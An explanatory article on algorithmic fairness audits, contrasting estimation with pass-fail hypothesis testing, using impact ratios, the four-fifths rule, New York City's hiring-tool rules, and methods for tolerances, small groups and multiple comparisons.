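# Algorithmic audits as estimates and as pass-fail tests

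## What does an algorithmic audit measure, and what are the ways of framing it?

An algorithmic audit evaluates an automated system's behavior against stated questions or criteria, usually to hold someone accountable. The system may screen job applications, score borrowers or filter online comments. In many audits, the auditor looks for discrimination by comparing how the system treats, for example, men and women or members of different ethnic groups, and expresses the comparison as a number. Researchers disagree on whether the auditor should report this number with its uncertainty or use it to decide if the system passes or fails.

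The basic method of algorithmic auditing is older than the software it examines. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, traces audit studies to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which used them in the 1970s to study the treatment of minority home buyers and renters. In a later study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to receive a callback than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers controlled the résumés and counted the callbacks without seeing how employers made their decisions. Much software auditing similarly controls a system's inputs and measures its outputs without observing how it produces them.

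### Who audits, and what they can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their relation to the organisation under audit. An internal auditor works for the organisation. An external auditor is independent but hired by the organisation, and a contract typically sets the scope of the audit. A third-party auditor has no such contract, and may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit. The relation affects how much people trust the result. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the findings.

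The law now requires some audits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year.

Auditors often have black-box access, which means they can only submit inputs to a system and see its outputs. Anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has this kind of access. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect the parts. They argue that auditors should have at least this much access because it yields evidence about the actual system people will face, while the company keeps its trade secrets. However, auditors cannot tell from outputs alone what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

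These limits seem to matter less than one might expect when auditors measure differences between groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had simulated auditors estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. The auditors had between 4 and 100 queries per estimate and varying access to the model's internals. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. Access to the internals was decisive, however, when the task was to catch a developer who had swapped in false answers. The classifiers had only five input features, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to commercial systems. The general result makes sense, though, because auditors can estimate a gap in average outputs from the outputs alone.

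Some audits involve no queries. Under the New York rules, the auditor normally works from records of how employers have used the tool, and may use test data only when those records are insufficient.

### Putting a disparity into a number

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. The simplest ones start from the selection rate, the share of a group's members whom the system selects. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which 100 Hispanic women apply for a job and 40 get an interview, so their selection rate is 40%.

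The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Raghavan and Kim (2026) describe a case in which 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit, which gives a ratio of 0.74. An auditor can instead subtract one rate from the other, for a difference of 23 percentage points.

An audit can compare two groups' selection rates by their ratio or their difference, and these can give quite different impressions. Choosing between them therefore means taking a position on what makes a disparity large. A tool that selects 50% of men and 42% of women has an impact ratio of 0.84, and so does a tool that selects 5% of men and 4.2% of women. But the difference is 8 percentage points for the first tool and 0.8 for the second.

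Neither number depends on whether the system's decisions were correct. To take that into account, auditors need a metric that uses the right answers, such as the gap in AUC between groups, which is a common choice. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the system ranks a positive case above a negative one. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. For example, a filter might score comments for hatefulness. If three hateful and two harmless comments mention a particular group, they form six pairs of one hateful and one harmless comment. If the filter gives the hateful comment the higher score in five of the six pairs, its AUC for that group is about 0.83. If it does so in only four of six pairs for another group, its AUC there is about 0.67, and the gap is about 0.17.

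*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the AUC because many commercial systems return scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, and the AUC does not depend on where an operator places the cut-off. But someone must first label every comment as hateful or harmless.

### One ratio, three sample sizes

Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring tool selects 50% of the men and 42% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor compares this ratio with a threshold, the metric value that a regulator or auditor uses to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. If the threshold is 0.80, the tool meets it.

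That value comes from US employment guidelines of 1978, which were still in the 2024 edition of the regulations (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Under their "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disproportionate harm to one group. The EEOC has since moved to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC projected final action for November 2026 and said other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

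Now suppose the auditor sees exactly the same rates in three audits of different sizes.

| Applicants in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Difference in selection rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 42 | 8 points | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 840 | 8 points | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,200 | 8 points | 0.84 |

As a description of these applicants, the ratio of 0.84 is exact in all three audits. Usually, however, the auditor wants to draw conclusions about the tool, including how it will treat future applicants. The applicants on record are then a sample, and another batch would have produced somewhat different rates. Statisticians call the gap between the sample figure and the true one sampling error. It tends to shrink as the sample grows.

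A worked example in the New York rules shows how much this can matter. The tool in the example selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. If it had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. One more selection among the 164 Black women in the same table would move their ratio only from 0.876 to 0.888. (The rules let an auditor leave a group as small as the 17 out of the ratio calculations, provided the summary still reports its size and selection rate.)

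*Access Denied* (2025) measured the effect more systematically by cutting audit samples by 70%. On average, only 68% of the estimates from these smaller samples stayed within the margin of uncertainty around the full-sample estimate. Where the disparity was low, a small sample could indicate bias against the wrong group.

Sampling error also does not always cancel out. The impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Even if two groups have identical true rates, chance will usually put one ahead in the sample, and the other's ratio will fall below 1. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites a related result by Lum and colleagues, who showed that sampling variability can inflate summaries of disparity. A larger sample reduces this problem but does not correct other faults in the data. The New York example leaves out 250 people whose sex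 or ethnicity the employer did not know. If the tool treated them differently from the rest, ten times as many records with the same omission would be just as misleading.

In all three cases, the auditor can truthfully say that the selection rates in this sample met the threshold. Whether the auditor can also say that the tool favours men, or that its true impact ratio is at least 0.80, depends on the number of applicants, because these are claims about the tool itself. The evidence can be good for one of these two claims and poor for the other.

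### The vocabulary of tests and intervals

One of statisticians' two main tools for such claims is the hypothesis test. It begins with a null hypothesis, the claim the auditor keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough. In the hiring example, the null hypothesis might be that the tool's true selection rates for men and women are equal.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as far from what it predicts as the actual data. For the hiring tool, it is the chance of seeing a difference of eight points or more between groups whose true rates are the same. A small p-value counts as evidence against equality, and auditors commonly reject the null hypothesis when it falls below 5%. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, the p-value cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true, though people often misread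 it that way.

Power is the probability that a test detects a violation of a given size if one exists. It usually rises with the number of applicants. If a test has little power, failing to find a disparity is weak evidence that none exists.

The other tool is the confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If an auditor drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not. A wide interval means that quite different true values are compatible with the data, which an estimate of 0.84 does not show on its own.

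### Three framings

These tools fit into three views of what an audit is supposed to produce.

In the compliance framing, the auditor decides whether a rule is met, with or without a statistical test. An auditor who uses no test simply compares the observed figure with a threshold, and so passes the hiring tool at 100, 2,000 and 10,000 applicants alike. This method is simple and easy to check, but *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, written soon after the US guidelines appeared, showed that applying the rule to observed rates can in many situations lead to large errors, both finding an impact where none exists and missing a real one. The guidelines allow for some of this. A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above it may still count if the difference is significant "in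 both statistical and practical terms".

In the testing framing, the auditor decides between two hypotheses, with controlled rates of error. Many researchers test whether a disparity is exactly zero, a test that uses no legal standard. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) object in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that the purpose of an audit is often to find out whether a disparity is large enough to be unacceptable. With enough applicants, a test against zero will flag a tool that selects 50% of men and 49.5% of women, a difference few regulators would care about, and with very few applicants it can miss a serious disparity. Testing the impact ratio against 0.80 avoids the mismatch between the test and the audit's purpose, and an audit that does so belongs to both the compliance and testing framings.

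In the estimation framing, an audit produces an estimate of a quantity and its uncertainty. The auditor of the hiring tool would report 0.84 with an interval around it, wide for 100 applicants and narrow for 10,000. The auditor doesn't have to give a verdict, but a reader with a threshold in mind can check where it falls relative to the interval. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) gives some reason to check. When the same models ran under different numerical settings, 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose 95% interval contained the threshold changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. This is suggestive at most, because the verdicts were split into these groups after the fact and share data.

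Real rules do not always fit one framing. New York's rules require employers to publish impact ratios but set no minimum, so an employer can comply whether its ratio is 0.84 or 0.48. The rules also do not require intervals for these ratios. They refer to a "statistically significant" audit but, as Cen and Alur point out, do not specify a null hypothesis, without which the phrase has no definite meaning.

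Cen and Alur describe the testing view, in which the null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption that the auditor needs enough evidence to overturn. Hartmann and colleagues propose the uncertainty view, in which the auditor narrows the range of plausible values for a metric and treats any pass-fail decision as a later step. They add that this view could reduce reliance on technical fairness metrics, but their experiments on query costs and estimation error do not test that claim.

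## How does an audit work as a pass-fail test?

To run an audit as a statistical test, someone first has to write the requirement in mathematical form. Cen and Alur use a function called *g*, which takes the system under audit, *f*, and returns a number. The system complies if and only if g(f) is zero or less. For the four-fifths rule, the function could be:

g(f) = 0.80 − (impact ratio of f)

A hiring tool with a true impact ratio of 0.84 has a g(f) of −0.04 and complies, while one with a true ratio of 0.75 has a g(f) of 0.05 and does not.

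Many other requirements fit this form. If a rule allows two groups' selection rates to differ by up to some margin, g is the size of the difference minus the margin. A difference of 8 percentage points passes if the margin is 10 points and fails if it is 5. If a rule limits the worst harm a system may do, g is the highest harm score on a chosen set of inputs minus the permitted maximum. Cen and Alur also use this form for the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly, by limiting how far apart two people's results can be relative to how much the people differ.

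The function g includes the metric and the threshold, so a regulator has to choose them before the test begins. Cen and Alur take these choices as given, because their paper is about how to carry out an audit, not what to audit for. The value of g(f) depends on the tool's true impact ratio, so the auditor must decide from a sample whether it is likely to be above or below zero.

### The four ingredients

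Cen and Alur break the test down into evidence, a decision rule, a tolerance for error and a model.

The evidence is whatever information the auditor has, such as a system's answers to queries or, under New York's hiring law, an employer's records.

The decision rule turns this evidence into a verdict of pass or fail. A simple rule passes any tool with a sample ratio of at least 0.80. A statistical rule also accounts for how far the sample ratio could be from the true ratio. Some rules combine several tests. For example, *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models inspections that check whether a company has removed a person's data from a trained AI model. Each inspection is a hypothesis test, and the company counts as compliant only if it passes all of them.

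The tolerance is the highest false positive rate the auditor will accept, where the false positive rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The test's power is its true positive rate, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing false positives usually reduces power too. A rule that never rejects the null hypothesis, for example, produces no false positives but also detects no violations. Auditors therefore tend to cap the false positive rate, often at 5%, and look for the rule with the most power under that cap. A rule that has the most power against every possible violation is called the uniformly most powerful test, but one does not always exist.

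The 5% cap is arbitrary, and the right cap depends on what happens after a rejection. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) applies hypothesis testing to academic publishers' rules on AI use. It accepts a loosely calibrated test if a flag only moves a paper up the queue for human reading. But if a flag can lead to a misconduct case, the publisher should be able to state the error rate and the assumptions behind it.

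Those assumptions are the model, the last ingredient. For a hiring tool, the auditor might assume that the applicants on record are a random sample of the people the tool will assess in the future. False positive rates and power are probabilities, so they are meaningless without some such assumption and can be badly wrong if it is false. If an employer hands over records only from the three months when its tool treated men and women most equally, the auditor can do the same calculation, but the 5% cap no longer holds.

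### Two presumptions

The auditor still has to choose the null hypothesis, and there are two natural options. Under a presumption of compliance, the null hypothesis is that g(f) is at most zero, and the tool passes unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the null hypothesis is that g(f) is above zero, and the tool fails unless the evidence in its favor is strong enough.

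Cen and Alur compare the evidence needed to reject the null hypothesis to the legal burden of proof. The auditor or regulator bears this burden when compliance is presumed, and the company bears it when non-compliance is presumed.

The auditor's presumption also determines whom the 5% cap on false positives protects. If the auditor presumes compliance, a false positive means failing a tool that meets the rule, so the cap protects employers. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, it means passing a tool that breaks the rule, so the cap protects applicants.

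### Testing the hiring tool

The hiring tool from the previous section selects 50% of men and 42% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. To test this ratio against 0.80, the auditor can use its natural logarithm, which tends to follow a normal curve more closely than the ratio does. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) reviews several methods for testing such ratios. It recommends the logarithm for small samples and the plain ratio for larger ones.

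The auditor needs to know how much the logarithm would typically vary from one sample to another. This is its standard error:

standard error = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates for men and women, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. With 100 applicants in each group, the two terms are 0.50/50 = 0.0100 and 0.58/42 = 0.0138. The square root of their sum, 0.0238, is about 0.154.

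The logarithm of 0.84 is 0.049 above the logarithm of 0.80, or about a third of a standard error. If the true ratio were exactly 0.80, a sample ratio at least this high would occur about 38% of the time. This is the p-value for showing compliance, and it is one-sided because only ratios above the threshold count as evidence of compliance. The p-value for showing a violation is the probability of a sample ratio this low or lower, about 62%.

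| Applicants in each group | Standard error | p-value for showing compliance | p-value for showing a violation | Result if compliance is presumed | Result if non-compliance is presumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.154 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Pass | Fail |
| 2,000 | 0.035 | 0.08 | 0.92 | Pass | Fail |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | Below 0.001 | Above 0.999 | Pass | Pass |

At the 5% level, the tool passes all three audits if the auditor presumes compliance, but only the largest if the auditor presumes non-compliance, so the results of the two smaller audits depend on the presumption.

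With small samples, the presumption can decide the result across a wide range of ratios. Suppose again that each group has 100 applicants and that the tool selects 50 of the men. An auditor who presumes compliance will fail the tool only if it selects 29 women or fewer, a ratio of at most 0.58. But an auditor who presumes non-compliance will fail it even if it selects 50 women, because equal selection rates in such a small sample are not quite strong enough evidence that the true ratio is above 0.80. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the presumption matters only for ratios between about 0.78 and 0.82.

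When the auditor presumes compliance and has little data, a pass can be very weak evidence that the tool complies. A tool that selects 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, has a true impact ratio of 0.70. It would fail the test only about 20% of the time with 100 applicants in each group, but about 97% of the time with 2,000.

### How the presumption changes the incentive to share data

The auditor's presumption may also affect how much data a company wants to provide. Given these numbers, an employer whose tool has a true ratio of 0.70 would much rather provide 100 records per group than 2,000 if the auditor presumes compliance. Cen and Alur argue that this presumption gives companies no incentive to share data unless the law forces them to, since a lack of evidence favors them.

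A presumption of non-compliance reverses the incentive, so an employer with a good tool wants the auditor to have more data. If the true ratio is 0.90, the tool has only about a one-in-five chance of passing with 100 applicants in each group, but about a 97% chance with 2,000.

A company with a bad tool has a different incentive. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a regulator that presumes a product is no better than a baseline and a company that privately knows how good the product is. The company decides whether to apply for approval and how much data to collect, and it pays for each additional data point. If the product is worse than the baseline, the company does best to submit the smallest sample allowed, because it can succeed only by luck and luck matters most in small samples. Likewise, if the hiring tool's true ratio is 0.75, it has about a 2% chance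 of passing with 100 applicants in each group and well under a 0.1% chance with 2,000. A regulator that presumes non-compliance may therefore still want to set a minimum sample size.

A presumption of non-compliance can also keep good products out. In the model by Hossain and colleagues, a company applies only if it expects the revenue from approval to cover its costs. If the regulator demands very strong evidence, some companies with effective products will not apply, and the researchers count these as errors too. For hiring tools, small employers would probably have the most trouble meeting the burden of proof. An employer with only 100 male and 100 female applicants may have no practical way to prove that a perfectly fair tool is fair.

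Regulators could soften this by making approval less all-or-nothing. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), the regulator offers a contract that caps how much the company can earn based on the strength of its evidence. It is hard to see how this would work for an employer, which does not usually earn money directly from its hiring tool.

Both papers use drug approval as their main example, so their conclusions may not fully apply to audits of algorithms. A drug company has often studied its product for years before a trial. An employer that bought a hiring tool from a vendor might have little idea whether the tool would pass, so it could not choose its sample size as strategically.

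### New York's "statistically significant" audits

Cen and Alur use New York City's hiring law to show what can go wrong when a rule uses the language of hypothesis testing without specifying a test. A result is statistically significant only if it leads the auditor to reject a null hypothesis, and the law's rules do not name one. A significant result therefore can never confirm the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a tool complies, and the tool does comply, it makes no sense to collect more data until the audit becomes significant, because the auditor could go on forever or stop at a false alarm.

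A worked example by the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) illustrates how much depends on the missing null hypothesis. The tool in the example selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The answer to whether this is statistically significant depends on what the auditor is testing:

| Null hypothesis | Approximate p-value | Significant at the 5% level? |
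|---|---|---|
| The true selection rates are equal | 0.01 | Yes |
| The true impact ratio is at least 0.80 | 0.78 | No |
| The true impact ratio is below 0.80 | 0.22 | No |

*§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, in the Rules of the City of New York, lets employers use test data in place of historical records if "insufficient historical data is available to conduct a statistically significant bias audit". In one of the examples that follow, an employment agency has used a tool for six months and does not have enough data. In another, an employer has "statistically significant data" from three years of use and may not rely on test data. Nothing in the passage requires the result of an audit to be significant, so Cen and Alur seem to read too much into it when they write that the law mandates a statistically significant audit.

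The phrase probably means that the auditor should have enough data for the audit to be informative. The closest statistical idea is power, but calculating power requires a null hypothesis, a significance level and the size of the violation to detect, and the rules specify none of these. In its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP confirms that it "has not set a specific requirement for statistical significance" and leaves the auditor to decide whether there are enough data. Cen and Alur's criticism is right to the extent that two auditors could look at the same six months of records and disagree about whether the employer may use test data, without either of them breaking the rules.

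The rules' other worked example does not help much. It uses historical data on 168 applicants whom a tool has scored for "culture fit". Some of its groups contain only four people, yet it gives an impact ratio for each without mentioning significance.

Cen and Alur also argue that if the null hypothesis is compliance, the law gives employers an incentive to release as little historical data as possible, because it does not specify a time period. DCWP's guidance partly supports this, since it allows an employer to limit the data to a certain region or period, although the audit should explain why. But according to the guidance, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, so an employer cannot fail the audit the way a drug can fail a trial. Any incentive to withhold data would have to come from something else, such as the risk of bad publicity or a lawsuit under anti-discrimination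 laws.

### What testing offers, and where it falls short

Cen and Alur see two main advantages in treating audits as tests. One is that the parts of a test have counterparts in legal procedure, which could help regulators and statisticians understand each other. For example, the null hypothesis corresponds to the presumption that a company has followed the law, which a regulator will understand even though they may not know the statistical term. In an earlier draft, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, they describe testing as a way to "translate" legal requirements into black-box tests.

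*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* describes how the burden of proof shifts in US housing law. The plaintiff must first prove that a policy has a discriminatory effect. The defendant can then try to prove that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same purpose. A test of an impact ratio can help with the first step, but it cannot show whether a policy is necessary or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The 5% level also has no clear legal counterpart. US civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a p-value does not give the probability that a claim is true.

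The other advantage of a test is that once a regulator has chosen the null hypothesis, the tolerance and the model, an auditor can calculate how much evidence and access the audit needs. Suppose the regulator presumes non-compliance, uses the 5% level and wants a tool with a true ratio of 0.90 to pass at least 80% of the time. If the tool selects half of the men, the auditor needs about 1,000 applicants in each group. If an employer has only 300, it is clear before the audit begins that it is unlikely to settle the matter.

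The access an auditor needs also depends on the question being tested. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is probably enough for New York's bias audits, provided auditors know the makeup of the applicant pool, because selection rates depend only on a tool's outputs. For other questions, such as whether the influence of someone's data has really been removed from a model, auditors may need to know more about how the model works.

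Testing is harder when a requirement covers every possible group or input. A single bad result can reveal a failure, but a long series of good results may only mean that the auditor looked in the wrong places. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) address this by testing two null hypotheses at once. The first is that the system performs well enough for every group above a certain size, and the second is that the auditor's search strategy will eventually find a group for which the system does not. Rejecting the second means that the system has passed this particular audit. Passing shows that the system is sound in general only if the auditor's strategy can find any failure that exists, and even then the proof holds only as the auditor's budget grows without limit, so Zhou and colleagues warn against broad claims of safety based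 on weak audits.

Cen and Alur acknowledge several limits of their framework. It tests one requirement at a time, and its error rates no longer hold if auditors reuse data or run many tests without correcting for this. The verdict also does little to help a company fix a problem. An employer might learn that its tool's impact ratio is too low without learning which part of the tool is responsible. And a rejected applicant cannot learn from the test whether the tool made a mistake in their case.

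Finally, a company might pass the test without meeting the purpose of the requirement. It could adjust a tool to do well on the inputs it expects the auditor to use, or give the auditor a different version from the one that assesses real applicants. Cen and Alur leave preventing such manipulation to future work. Until auditors can rule it out, even a test with a very low error rate may be accurate only for the system the company showed them.

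## How do tests handle tolerances, small groups, many groups and repeated checks?

The test of the hiring tool involved one threshold, two groups of equal size and a number of applicants fixed in advance. Audits are rarely this simple. A rule may permit small gaps, and some groups may contain only a few people. An auditor may also want to compare dozens of groups or monitor a system for months. Ignoring any of these complications can make a test misleading.

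### Allowing for small gaps

With enough data, even a tool that selects 50% of men and 49.5% of women will fail a test of exact equality. The p-value is about 0.48 with 10,000 applicants in each group, but about 0.03 with 100,000.

Tang and colleagues avoid this by testing whether a disparity is larger than an allowed amount, which they call the tolerance. (Cen and Alur use "tolerance" for the false positive rate an auditor will accept.) The auditor first decides which direction of disparity counts as harmful. The null hypothesis is that the disparity lies between zero and the tolerance. If the tolerance is one point, more data will make a tool with a disparity of half a point less likely to fail.

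The auditor also has to decide whether a false accusation or a missed violation is worse. Tang and colleagues offer a set of methods for each case. Violation certification limits false accusations, so it suits a formal finding that could lead to a penalty. Sensitivity screening limits missed violations, so it suits an early warning that only leads to a closer look.

The certification test uses empirical likelihood, which does not assume the data follow a normal curve or any other particular shape. The auditor gives each person in the data a weight and finds the most even weights that would make the disparity equal a candidate value. If the weights have to be very uneven, the value fits the data poorly. The auditor then compares the best fit among disparities within the tolerance with the best fit among all disparities in the harmful direction. If staying within the tolerance makes the fit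 much worse, the auditor declares a violation.

The test is most likely to wrongly declare a violation when the true disparity is exactly at the tolerance. Tang and colleagues set the cut-off so that, in this case, the false positive rate is 5% in large samples. For any smaller true disparity, the rate shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

The screening tests gain power by allowing more false alerts near the tolerance. With the settings in the paper, the most sensitive version raises an alert about 12.6% of the time when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance. It still raises one 5% of the time when the disparity is well below the tolerance, or even zero, because the test statistic includes differences between pairs of people in the same group. These differences average out to zero whatever the disparity is, so the alerts they cause are pure noise.

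Auditors may not need a separate screening test. They could instead run the certification test with a false positive rate of 12.6% at the tolerance. Under the paper's large-sample formulas, this would detect more violations than the most sensitive screening test and raise almost no alerts for disparities well below the tolerance.

Tang and colleagues applied their methods to COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. They counted a score of 5 or more as high-risk and measured what share of the 2,174 Black and white defendants with such scores went on to reoffend. With 90% confidence, this share was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones.

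If the tolerance is 1 point, the auditor can certify a violation. If it is 3 points, the auditor cannot.

However, a certified violation does not show who is harmed. Here, the result means that a high-risk label was a somewhat better predictor for Black defendants, which supports the claim by Northpointe, the tool's developer, that the tool was no less reliable for them. Earlier researchers used a different metric and found that the tool was more likely to mislabel Black defendants as high-risk.

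### Groups with few members

Auditors who consider race, sex and age together soon have very few people in some groups. A dataset with thousands of women may include only a few Native American women over 45. The usual large-sample method, the Wald test, divides the observed gap by its standard error and assumes the result follows a normal curve. This can be badly wrong for tiny groups. If a system rejects both members of a group of two, the formula treats the group's true rejection rate as exactly 100%.

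Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose choosing the method according to the amount of data. The auditor counts favorable and unfavorable decisions separately for people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the Wald test, and otherwise a Bayesian method.

The Bayesian method starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone sees the data. By default, Ferrara and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible. The auditor updates the prior with the four counts, draws many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true gap if the model and prior are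 right. If the interval excludes zero, the auditor rejects the hypothesis of equal treatment.

The table compares the two methods on the Adult dataset, which comes from US census data. Ferrara and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The intervals are for the gap, in percentage points, between a group's rate of positive predictions and everyone else's.

| Group | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
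|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 whose recorded race is "other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

With two girls, the Wald interval is far too narrow, implying that the auditor knows the gap to within about a point. The Bayesian interval shows that the auditor knows almost nothing about it. For the largest group, the two methods nearly agree.

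But the Bayesian interval for the two girls depends heavily on the prior. The model predicted a high income for neither girl and for about 20% of everyone else. The flat prior gives the girls' group an average estimate of 25%, which makes them look slightly favored. When Ferrara and colleagues instead used priors based on the training data, the top of the interval fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 3.7. They acknowledge that even a flat prior is a modeling choice.

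An auditor can learn little from a very small group, whatever the method. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many members of a group a system would have to reject before an auditor could call the group disadvantaged at the 5% level. If the system rejects 30% of people overall, it would have to reject at least 6 members of a group of 10. If it rejects 50% overall, it would have to reject at least 9.

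The problem is worse for very selective systems. If a system rejects 90% of everyone, an auditor needs a group of at least 35 people to demonstrate discrimination, even if the system rejects every member because of their race. If the system treated the group like everyone else, 35 rejections in a row would still happen by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), and a shorter run would be more likely. Many hiring tools are about this selective, so failing to find a disparity in a small group often provides very little information about the tool.

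Ferrara and colleagues also compared their size-adaptive test with a simple rule that flags any gap above 10 points. They randomly split the COMPAS and Adult datasets into training and test data 20 times and audited a newly trained model each time. For one small COMPAS group, the simple rule flagged a violation in roughly half of the 20 audits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result in all of them. Changing the minimum count at which the auditor switches methods made little difference. Across all the Adult audits, the test found 1,098 violations with a minimum of 10 and 1,097 with a minimum of 30.

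These results show that the test is stable, but not that it is accurate, since nobody knows the true disparities in these datasets. A test with almost no power in a tiny group will also give very consistent answers. Because its null hypothesis is exact equality, the test can also flag trivial gaps, as described above. In one large Adult group, it found a violation although the gap was below 10 points. Ferrara and colleagues present this as a violation the simple rule missed, but whether it matters depends on how large a gap is acceptable.

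### Comparing many groups

The size-adaptive test also applies the 5% level to each group separately, so false alarms become likely when there are many groups. If a system treats 20 groups perfectly fairly and an auditor runs an independent test on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 58 groups, it is about 95%. An auditor who tests enough groups and reports only the worst result can make almost any system look biased.

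The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each test would use a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm would be at most 5%. But this greatly reduces power. If a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a given violation 80% of the time, the corrected test would detect it only about 37% of the time.

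The correction is also stricter than necessary when groups overlap. The results for Black women and for young Black women tend to rise and fall together, so testing both adds less risk of a false alarm than testing two unrelated groups. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for this with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

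The auditor draws a new dataset of the same size from the original one, at random and with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then recalculates every group's disparity and records the largest amount by which any disparity exceeds its original estimate. After repeating this 500 times, the auditor finds the margin that this largest amount stayed below in 90% of the draws, and subtracts it from every original estimate to get a set of lower bounds. Estimates for small groups fluctuate more than those for large ones, so Cherian and Candès rescale the errors to give each group a margin suited to its size.

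In large samples, there is a 90% chance that all the lower bounds are correct at once. The auditor can therefore pick out the most worrying group after seeing the results without invalidating its bound. With less data, the guarantee is only approximate. In three sets of simulations with 100 observations, all the bounds were correct between 81.5% and 84% of the time. With 1,600 observations, this rose to between 88% and 91%.

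Cherian and Candès also used COMPAS data, and at the 90% level they found a gap of at least 1.87 points in how often high-risk defendants reoffended. Tang and colleagues present their own bound of 2.51 points as stronger, but the comparison is not quite fair, partly because they used 2,174 defendants and Cherian and Candès used 2,525. More importantly, Tang and colleagues treated their estimate of the white defendants' rate as exact, while Cherian and Candès's bootstrap re-estimates this rate in every draw. Tang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the error in that estimate is negligible, which is doubtful with a few hundred or a thousand people. Their bound may be higher partly because they ignored this error.

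#### Flagging and certifying

An auditor with results for many groups can use them to flag the groups that a system treats badly or to certify the groups for which it performs acceptably. Cherian and Candès argue that a false certificate is worse than a false flag, so when certifying they limit the probability of issuing even one false certificate (the family-wise error rate). When flagging, they instead limit the expected share of flags that are false (the false discovery rate). If this limit is 10%, an auditor who flags 30 groups should expect up to about three of the flags to be wrong.

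To control the false discovery rate, Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises down the list. With 20 groups and a 10% false discovery rate, the limits are 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit and flags its group and every group above it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.8% and 1.2% and the rest are above 20%, the auditor flags three groups, whereas a Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would flag only one.

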